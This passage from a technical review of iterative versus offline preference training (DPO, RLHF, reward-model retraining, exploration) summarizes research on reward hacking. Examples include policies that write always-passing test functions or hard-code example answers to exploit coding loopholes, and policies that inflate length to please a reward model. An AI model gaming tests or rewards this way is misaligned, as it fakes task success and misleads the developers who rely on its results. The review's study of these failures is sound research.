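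*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of runs, with 325 under 33 recipes that differ in model size, learning rate, number of responses per prompt and order of prompts. Each run trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so the policy could write its own version that passed anything. In the other, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code their answers. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were exploits.

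The initial rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could take much longer to reach a rate of one half. Onset also varied widely between recipes that started from the same policy, and it varied between repeated runs of one recipe. It tended to come earlier with more responses per prompt, and when training started with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones until late in training, when few correct answers remain to compete with the exploits.

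To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or anything else on each prompt. It samples outcomes, weights them by their group-normalized reward and updates the probabilities. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes the log-odds of a behavior on a given prompt by

$$\eta\,(A\,d + b)$$

where $d$ is how far training has already shifted those log-odds and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The terms $A$ and $b$ depend on the latest samples. $A$ strengthens or weakens shifts that have already occurred, and $b$ adds new ones, including the effect of rewards earned on other prompts.

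The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when the team used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the team recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator is still more accurate. The team also used the simulator to help choose four prompt orders, which delayed the real onset by 97% on average relative to four standard orders.

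In the simulator runs where hard-coding was possible, programs that passed the examples because of an ordinary mistake were fairly common at first. Blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. As with Zhang's false positives, the rare exploit worked on many problems, while each common error was specific to one.

The main findings of *SimHack* and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* don't conflict, because the papers address different questions. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits competing within one run, where all of them shared the same learning rate, prompts and number of responses. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs that differed in these settings, and measured when exploitation reached half of all responses instead of when it first rose by 5 points. The exposure formula includes the number of responses per step and correctly implies that more responses make exploitation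 happen earlier. It leaves out the learning rate, the order of the prompts, and how easily a reward on one prompt changes behavior on others.

Lyu and colleagues' own results show the same limitation. Families with high exposure stayed flat on easy problems, and the two-family runs were faster than the timing formula predicted. The studies would conflict only if 1.92 rewards per step were a fixed safety limit. A developer who changes the learning rate or the mix of problems would have to remeasure that limit.

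## Iterative training and the effect of fresh labels

A developer who finds that a policy has learned an exploit can collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and train again. Iterative DPO makes this a routine:

1. The latest policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeler picks the better response in each pair.
3. The developer updates the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
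4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

Whether iterative training removes an exploit or strengthens it depends mainly on who or what labels each new batch. People can label the whole batch, or a frozen proxy can, such as a reward model fitted before the first round. Alternatively, people can label part of each batch, and developers can retrain a reward model on those labels before optimizing the policy against it. In all three cases, an exploit that the policy has started to produce will appear in the next batch. People may then reject it, and a retrained reward model can learn from their rejections, but a frozen proxy that already overrated the exploit will continue to do so.

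*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives how the labels move the policy. A gradient step makes a response more likely if the labeler picks it over the responses it is paired with more often than the policy's current implicit rewards predict, and less likely if the labeler picks it less often. This result leaves out the spillover between similar responses. If a judge picks an exploit 88% of the time, the exploit keeps becoming more likely, whatever its true quality, until its implicit reward is 2 points above that of the other responses, because $\sigma(2) = 0.88$.

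Offline DPO follows the same rule, but only for responses in its dataset. In iterative DPO, the rule applies to an exploit as soon as the policy samples it.

The choice of reference policy also matters. Some developers keep the original reference throughout, while others replace it with the latest policy after each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* points out that replacing it compounds the optimization. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward $r$, then after $K$ rounds

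$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/K$. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that a one-in-a-million exploit scores 2 points above everything else. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy gives the exploit about seven times in a million, however many rounds there are. If the reference moves each round, the exploit makes up more than half of the optimal policy's responses after seven rounds.

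### How coverage improves from round to round

The earlier coverage theorems assume a fixed data distribution. *Coverage Improvement* analyzes how the distribution changes and proves that plain iterative DPO can need far fewer comparisons than any offline method.

The proof uses a simplified policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ their weights. The target policy has the ideal weights $\theta^*$. Coverage is good if the features vary as much in the sampled responses as in the target's. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy whose weights are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Since $C(r) \le e^{2r}$, a policy close to the target always covers it well.

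After a round with $n$ comparisons, the new distance satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the remaining constants. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance further.

The table gives an example that treats the bound as exact. In this example, the starting policy is at distance 5, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, and each batch is just large enough for the first round to halve the distance. The last column gives the distance for an offline learner that gets the same total number of comparisons, all from the starting policy.

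| Round | Coverage constant of the sampling policy | Distance after iterative DPO | Distance after offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 148 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.017 | 1.25 |

The offline learner would need about 21,000 batches to get as close as the iterative learner gets with four.

In general, the iterative learner's error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To get within $\varepsilon$ of a target at distance $R$, an offline learner needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Iterative DPO needs about $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. The offline figure is a minimax lower bound, so no method using only pairs from the starting policy can beat it on every problem. Its proof uses a hard case in which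 the target is nearly uniform and the starting policy is heavily skewed, so offline training may need fewer comparisons on ordinary datasets.

Both kinds of learner need a first batch of about $C(R)$ comparisons before they make reliable progress. Iteration speeds up learning about responses the starting policy sometimes gives, but helps much less with responses that never appear in the first batch.

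The experimental results are consistent with the direction the theory predicts. On TL;DR, a Pythia-1.4B policy improved over five rounds of DPO with labels from a larger Pythia reward model. When DPO ran for five epochs on only the first round's data, the policy leveled off early and got worse after the first epoch. Another experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts and a different reward model, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the results on AlpacaEval 2.

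| Policy | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

The iterative policy was behind after its first round and pulled ahead only later, as one would expect if the benefit comes from better data in later batches. But these runs can't confirm the exponential rate, because they had few rounds and nobody knows the distance to the target.

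### What happens when the labeler is wrong

The convergence proof assumes that the labeler's choices follow the true reward. The paper briefly notes that if they don't, the learned preferences will converge to the labeler's own.

The following claim about exploits is inferred from the proof; the paper doesn't make it. Suppose the labeler is consistently wrong, and its choices follow Bradley-Terry with a reward $\tilde r$ that overrates some response. The proof uses nothing about the true reward except that it generates the labels. Replacing $r^*$ with $\tilde r$ therefore gives the same fast convergence, now to the policy that is optimal for $\tilde r$, exploits included, provided that the features can represent $\tilde r$ and the first batch covers the new target. A batch of several thousand pairs easily covers an exploit that starts at 1% probability but not one that starts at one in a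 million, so here too the theory is little help in predicting when a run will first find such a rare exploit.

A related theorem in the same paper allows for an imperfect labeler. It covers reward distillation, in which the policy learns to match the differences between a reward model's scores instead of learning from its choices. The theorem bounds the final error by the largest of three terms. Two of them shrink with more data or more rounds, but the third is the reward model's own error, which more training on its scores cannot remove.

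This third term can be tiny even when there is a serious exploit, because the theorem averages the error over responses from the ideal policy. In the earlier one-in-10,000 example, the ideal policy gives the exploit about five times in a billion at $\beta = 0.1$, so the reward model's average error is about 0.0000002 even after dividing its scores by $\beta$. Yet the optimal policy for those scores gives the exploit 69% of the time.

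Checking the labeler on the starting policy's responses has a similar weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Under the starting policy, the proxy reward correlates positively with true quality, but it is highest for a "hack" that the policy produces 2% of the time. Only about 4% of random pairs from that policy would include the hack, so the labeler could pass a test on the first batch and do much worse once the hack becomes common.

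*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyze a version of this problem in which the learner keeps collecting data. Their learner can choose only among a limited set of reward functions, none of which need match the true reward. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error, on any prompt and response, of the best function in the set. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall in the KL-penalized objective is at most on the order of

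$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[d \log(NT/\delta) + T\zeta^2\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of functions in the set, $d$ measures their complexity, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term grows slowly, so its share per round disappears over time. The second leaves a possible shortfall of about $\zeta^2/\beta$ in every round. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.1 per round, before constant factors.

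This result only partly supports the inference about a wrong labeler. It supports the point that more rounds need not remove an error built into the reward. But Hong and colleagues' learner receives noisy observations of the true reward, and its error comes from its restricted set of functions. If its policy tries an exploit, the observed reward is low, and a more flexible reward model could learn from that. A consistently wrong labeler rates the exploit as good, so a more flexible model would only copy the labeler's mistake more exactly.

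### Retraining the reward model each round

New judgments can correct a reward model because they cover the policy's current responses. If an exploit makes up 5% of those responses, about 98 of 1,000 new pairs will contain it. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses will probably be missing from the batch, but at that rate it does little harm. A fixed dataset drawn from the starting policy, which rarely produced the exploit, may contain no pairs that show what is wrong with it.

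Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant was the first to use this approach. Its reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring responses, which were too rare in the original data. Wolf and colleagues measured how well repeated retraining prevents overoptimization.

They used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. A model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the human labelers, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. The policy was a small Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Each of four rounds had three stages:

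1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them.
2. The team trained a new proxy reward model on the labels.
3. The team optimized a policy against the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Slight overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method tested.

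Average scores did not show all of the remaining disagreement between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, which can reveal disagreements about the highest-scoring responses. At high KL divergence, the distributions diverged again in every round, but fastest in the first.

Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as many comparisons as in the first, and more data reduces overoptimization by itself. However, runs that used only the latest 1,000 instructions also avoided the collapse. Their reward models had no more labels than in the first round, so the improvement must have come from which responses the labels covered.

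Old labels may still be useful after a policy has stopped using an exploit. If the reward model learns only from the latest policy's responses, its new data may not show that the exploit is bad, and the model could start to overrate it again. This could be one reason why keeping all the data worked better, but Wolf and colleagues didn't track individual exploits, so they couldn't separate this effect from the effect of having more data.

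Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. With the smaller proxies, averaging the models' scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or using the lowest score among the models came close to the runs that kept all the data.

#### Where each round's policy should start

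After a reward model has learned to penalize an exploit, training still has to remove the exploit from any policy that already uses it. Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for each round: the original fine-tuned model, the policy from the previous round, and a blend of the previous round's starting weights and final weights.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Each restart discards the exploits that the last policy learned but keeps the information about them from the labels. It also discards the useful progress made in earlier rounds.

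Continuing from the previous policy worked worst. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The team attributes this to falling entropy, meaning that the policies' responses had become less varied after so much optimization. A policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer rarely samples a better one, so training has few better answers to reinforce, even with an accurate reward model.

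Blending the weights gave steady gains on average, especially with the larger reward model, but it didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly.

The experiment favors fresh labels because the gold model provides the labels and defines success. Human labelers would bring their shared preferences into every round, so a liking for lists would survive the retraining. The models are also very small, and 200 nats is far more movement than most developers allow.

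### Seeking out uncertain responses

Ordinary iterative DPO labels whatever responses the policy produces. Optimistic exploration instead encourages the policy to try responses whose quality is uncertain. If such a response is good, the policy has found an improvement, and if it is bad, the new label corrects the estimate. This is the opposite of the pessimism used in offline training, where no later label can correct a mistake.

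*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) shows why ordinary sampling can be too slow. Its example has only two responses, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. For small $\beta$, online DPO with one comparison per round has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

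Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here each $\tilde y_i$ is a response sampled from the reference policy. Minimizing the extra term makes these ordinary responses less likely, so probability moves to others, including unfamiliar ones. Offline DPO can also accidentally move probability to unfamiliar responses, but in XPO the policy then samples them and a labeler evaluates each sampled response.

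The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy, not on how well the reference policy covers them. With two possible responses, a dataset split evenly between them gives a coverage constant of 2, however rare the better response is under the reference policy. The guarantee assumes that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

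VPO, from Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, covers optimism and pessimism with one formula. It fits a reward function to the comparisons but adds a preference for rewards under which the best policy would have a high value (online) or a low value (offline). Let $J^*(r)$ be that best value. Since Bradley-Terry uses only reward gaps, the method fixes the average reward at zero under some chosen "calibration" policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Averaging $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ over that policy's responses then gives

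$$J^*(r) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\log Z] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Raising $J^*$ pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's responses, as in XPO, and lowering it pulls the policy towards them. When the calibration policy represents the preferred responses, the supervised terms in POWER and in the offline version of DPO-COV also pull the policy towards those responses.

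Researchers disagree about whether these bonuses produce much exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that adding $J^*(r)$ under a KL penalty leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They count VPO among the affected methods, but their lemma has no equivalent of VPO's calibration condition, which makes the bonus depend on the policy, so the lemma doesn't clearly apply to VPO. Their own bonus explicitly raises rewards for responses to which the reference policy gives low probability, and they found that it led models to sample more of them.

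Optimism may also be unnecessary when $\beta$ is large. Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall of online learning without optimism grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But their bound for general preferences includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. This is consistent with the result of Xie and colleagues, whose example is hard because $\beta$ is small.

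#### Exploration with a flawed labeler

The two-response example also suggests that exploration can hurt when the labeler is wrong, although Xie and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose the rare response is junk, but the labeler prefers it exactly as often as the original labeler preferred the good response. The labels are unchanged, so every method behaves as before. At $\beta = 0.01$, online DPO may well miss the junk for 134,000 rounds, which now protects the policy. XPO would find the junk much sooner and reinforce it.

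Exploration therefore makes more exploits reachable when the proxy is frozen. If humans who recognize the junk labeled the outputs, exploration would instead help by exposing the weakness early and producing labels against it.

*Coverage Improvement* proposes another way to reach rare responses, with the same risk. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes in advance to span the full range of features. In theory, two rounds are enough, regardless of how well the starting policy covers the target. But a flawed labeler would see many unusual responses from the first round on.

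The online version of DPO-COV combines optimism with a correction for wrong labels. Chen and colleagues prove that its average shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$37\,(3+e^R)\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{G}{T}\Big[\log\big(4TN/\delta\big) + \|\xi^*\|_1\Big]}$$

where $G$ measures how well some policy could cover all the others, $N$ is now the size of a finite approximation to the set of reward functions, and $\|\xi^*\|_1$ is the total corruption, added up over all comparisons. The bound shrinks at the usual rate if the total corruption grows no faster than $\log T$.

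That condition fits scattered labeling mistakes but not an exploit that the policy has adopted. Suppose a judge overrates an exploit by 2 points. Early on, few comparisons include the exploit, so the corruption is close to zero. This method always compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference, so once the policy always gives the exploit, almost every comparison has a corruption of 2. The total then grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound no longer shrinks. Because the policy's learning changes how corrupt its data are, a low error rate in the first rounds is poor evidence about later ones.

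### Drift over several rounds

The format experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues are the clearest measured case of an error growing under a frozen proxy. Three rounds of iterative DPO increased the use of bold text much more than offline DPO did, although the moving reference policy may account for part of the difference.

Self-rewarding training has no outside labeler. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own responses and trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The average response more than doubled in length over two rounds of this training. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, but the benchmark did not yet adjust for length. The judge changed with the policy each round, but the process added no new information about quality, so nothing would have corrected a bias toward long answers.

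The Llama-3 runs in *Coverage Improvement* are a counterexample. Their reward model was frozen too, but the win rate rose in all three rounds of iterative DPO. The length-adjusted win rate stayed about 2 points above the raw one, compared with 0.6 points for the starting policy. If the responses had become more verbose, the raw rate would have risen relative to the adjusted one, so length doesn't explain these gains. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests were slightly higher at the end than at the start.

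REBEL, a different method in the same study, did show a small decline. It fits the policy to differences in reward-model scores and moves its reference each round. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% after the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already learned kept improving and ended at 44.1%. The paper had predicted this pattern because moving the reference compounds the optimization, but a one-point difference on this benchmark could easily be chance.

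Three rounds without visible drift are also weak evidence about what would happen by a tenth round. The reward model in the Llama-3 runs may have had no exploit common enough for the policy to find in three rounds, and GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the results, would have missed any bias it shared with the reward model.

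## Controlled comparisons of offline and online training

Most comparisons of offline and online training change the loss, the data and the amount of tuning at once. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same. They used IPO to train some policies offline, on a fixed dataset, and others online, on pairs that the current policy sampled during training.

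The team, from Google DeepMind, used four public preference datasets: TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "golden" model replaced human judges. It had 11 billion parameters and relabeled every pair before training. Offline training ran IPO directly on the relabeled pairs. Online training first fitted a proxy preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new samples. The proxy and the policies had 770 million parameters each. The golden model judged each policy against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

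In both offline and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, as it had in Rafailov and colleagues' offline runs. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The gap between the peaks was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain online training's advantage, because the team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one setting online.

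### Data coverage

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap between offline and online training. The explanation closest to coverage theory is that online training uses a wider range of responses because it samples from a policy that keeps changing.

To test it, the team saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy offline on the saved pairs. They shuffled the pairs first, because training on them in their original order, with the same loss and starting policy, would repeat the online run. The shuffled dataset contains the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run.

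Shuffling removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets, where the policies trained on shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline policies. On the Chatbot Arena data, they came much closer to policies trained online. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

By the usual measure, the shuffled data cover the final online policy very well. If the last tenth of the pairs came from policies close to the final one, any response is at least about a tenth as likely in the dataset as under the final policy, so the coverage ratio for that policy is at most about 10. Having good responses in the dataset was evidently not enough. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorems, which guarantee nothing for DPO or IPO without global coverage.

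A likely reason order matters is that shuffling makes an untrained policy learn from responses written late in the run, which it would rarely generate itself. The squeezing effect should also be worst when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Tang and colleagues didn't test this mechanism.

### Data quality, classification, loss and model size

Another possible explanation was that the original responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a high win rate, to generate both responses in every pair, and the golden model labeled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. In theory, IPO's optimum maximizes the win rate against the policy that generated the data, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so one might expect the trained policy to end up much closer to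 the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response. The penalty could also have kept the policy close to its starting point.

The team also tested whether online training outperforms offline training because its labels come from a better classifier. The proxy models ranked 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies classified the dataset's pairs at about chance level, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies. Both kinds of training lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses, and offline training lowered it more.

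The team also replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred response in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. Coverage does seem to explain the gap for this loss. That makes sense, because imitation never trains the model to lower the probability of a rejected response, so it doesn't free up probability that could move to other responses.

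The team also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The larger policies had higher peaks, and the gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly with size but didn't close. On two of the three datasets tested, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster. The order of the data may therefore matter less for large models, although even the 11-billion-parameter policy is small by current standards.

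### Pairs close to the starting policy

Changing which policies generated the two responses in each pair did help offline training. Tang and colleagues used responses from the starting policy and from online checkpoints at steps 800 and 4,000, and the golden model labeled all the pairs.

Offline training did better when at least one response came from the starting policy. Pairing a response from step 800 with one from step 4,000 gave a strong contrast but worked badly, as did taking both from step 4,000. The original dataset was hard to beat. Its responses were already close to the starting policy, because that policy had learned to imitate both responses in every pair.

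Such pairs resemble the first batches of an online run, so the policy can at least make the same first improvement. They can't show what happens after the policy has changed.

### Why the same pairs can produce a better policy

Online training's advantage over offline training is surprising because the reward model learns from the same pairs as the offline policy. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, sampling and scoring more responses can't add information about what annotators prefer. Swamy and colleagues tried to find out where the advantage comes from.

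One comparison used DPO to train Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization dataset, both offline and online. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer, and was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policy. In each online round, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Adding one online round after offline DPO raised the policy's win rate without new human labels, and did better than a second epoch of offline DPO.

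The results count against several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely made optimization easier. An online round still improved the DPO policy when the starting policy wrote every pair, although the advantage should have shrunk there if it came from reward models being better at learning from varied data. Weak regularization can't fully explain the advantage either, because offline and online training used the same regularizer.

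Their preferred explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking it requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline DPO searches all policies.

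DPO also learns a reward, but builds it from next-token probabilities. Those probabilities have to reflect the value of every way a half-written response could continue, which is a much more complicated function than a score for the finished text. Consistent with this, DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model on held-out pairs, and worse at picking the best of $n$ summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

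If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

- With summaries of only two words, an online round improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most, compared with a gap of 10 to 12 points in experiments on normal summaries.
- With ROUGE-L as the true reward, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, an online round gave no improvement. Anyone who knew enough to compute this score could simply copy the human summary.

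Both predictions held, but neither test distinguishes this explanation well from the alternatives. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a summary that wasn't in its input, so it may simply have been inaccurate.

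*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that separate reward models generalize better. It presents evidence against one explanation, that implicit rewards struggle on tasks where generation is harder than verification because the same model has to do both. It reports that implicit rewards often do worse when the wording of the responses changes.

The advantage of a separate reward model is therefore better established than its cause. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much of the gap between offline and iterative DPO a separate reward model accounts for. They fitted a reward model to Anthropic's dialogue pairs, relabeled by a golden model, then trained a policy offline to match the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels.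 Their method, DP3O, never samples from the policy. Its win rate was 68.0%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses. DP3O closed about half of the gap, and it trained in 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

### When the reward model is the weak link

The explanation based on simple verifiers assumes that the reward model is good. Shi and colleagues predicted that a limited reward model can make RLHF worse than DPO, and tested this with GPT-2 Large models on a safety dataset. They used an off-the-shelf harmlessness model to provide the true reward.

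Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and RLHF with the true reward then beat DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO beat RLHF. RLHF also lost when both were weak, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. These runs used online DPO, so they compare ways of using a reward rather than offline and online data. Shi and colleagues think a weak reward model may also explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper.

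When the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and that set excludes the true reward, RLHF does no better than offline DPO, but online DPO can outperform both. A model that can't represent the true reward must make errors on some responses. Online DPO trains on new pairs sampled from the current policy, so it can be most accurate on the responses that policy gives. RLHF trains its reward model before the policy starts to change, so it can't shift the errors to other responses as the policy changes.

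Shi and colleagues also show that DPO can need more data than a separate reward model, even when the policy and the reward model can both represent the right answer. In their two-token example, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is about $d/n$. DPO can't benefit from the simple reward because the policy's first token must also reflect the value of what follows. The reward model's advantage may be modest in practice. They cite work in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of the features. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 5% of the features, the reward model's error is only about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants, and achieving it requires a computationally demanding search over sets of features. In their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the separate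 reward model did outperform DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a bad reward model more directly by flipping some of the labels in their dataset before training Pythia 2.8B. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
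| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 16.8% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, offline DPO hardly changed the model, but iterative DPO made it much worse. Iterative DPO's win rate was 24.4% after one round and fell in each of the next two. All the methods started from the same bad labels, so the damage came from optimizing new samples against a reward model that had learned almost nothing. Iterative DPO trained on the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest, which probably turned a weak, mostly accidental preference into a strong training signal.

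### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta isolated the effect of fresh samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. Even the offline runs used the starting policy's own responses and the same scorers as the online runs, so a better scorer can't explain any gap.

Swamy and colleagues also sampled from the starting policy in their first online round, so that round would count as offline on Meta's scale. Their comparison mainly measures the effect of adding a separate reward model, while Meta's measures the effect of drawing new samples from the updated policy.

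The table gives accuracy on two maths benchmarks and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate is adjusted for length.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
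| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval 2. On the maths tasks, refreshing every 100 updates ($s = 100$) worked as well as refreshing at every update. On chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable with the settings used. Whether training used DPO or GRPO made much less difference than whether the responses were stale or fresh.

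The chat reward model favored long answers, and the team saw the policy exploit this by producing longer responses during online and semi-online training. To counter this, they selected checkpoints for evaluation by reward divided by response length, and the table reports those checkpoints.

On maths, some runs failed in the opposite way. When the reference policy stayed fixed, online DPO could collapse to extremely short answers. Early in training, short answers were more often correct, so the preferred response in a pair tended to be the shorter one. The paper calls the collapse reward hacking, but it looks more like extrapolation from that early pattern, because accuracy on held-out problems also fell and the checker didn't reward the wrong answers. The collapse happened even though the policy was sampling online and the scorer was reliable.

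### The case for offline methods

Hu and colleagues accept that online training often performs better but give three reasons to keep working on offline methods. First, most comparisons have tested DPO and similar methods, so a better offline loss might change the result. Second, many supporters of online training still use DPO-style losses on fresh samples, so the flaws of those losses matter in both regimes. Third, offline training is simpler and cheaper, which helps with prototypes and small budgets.

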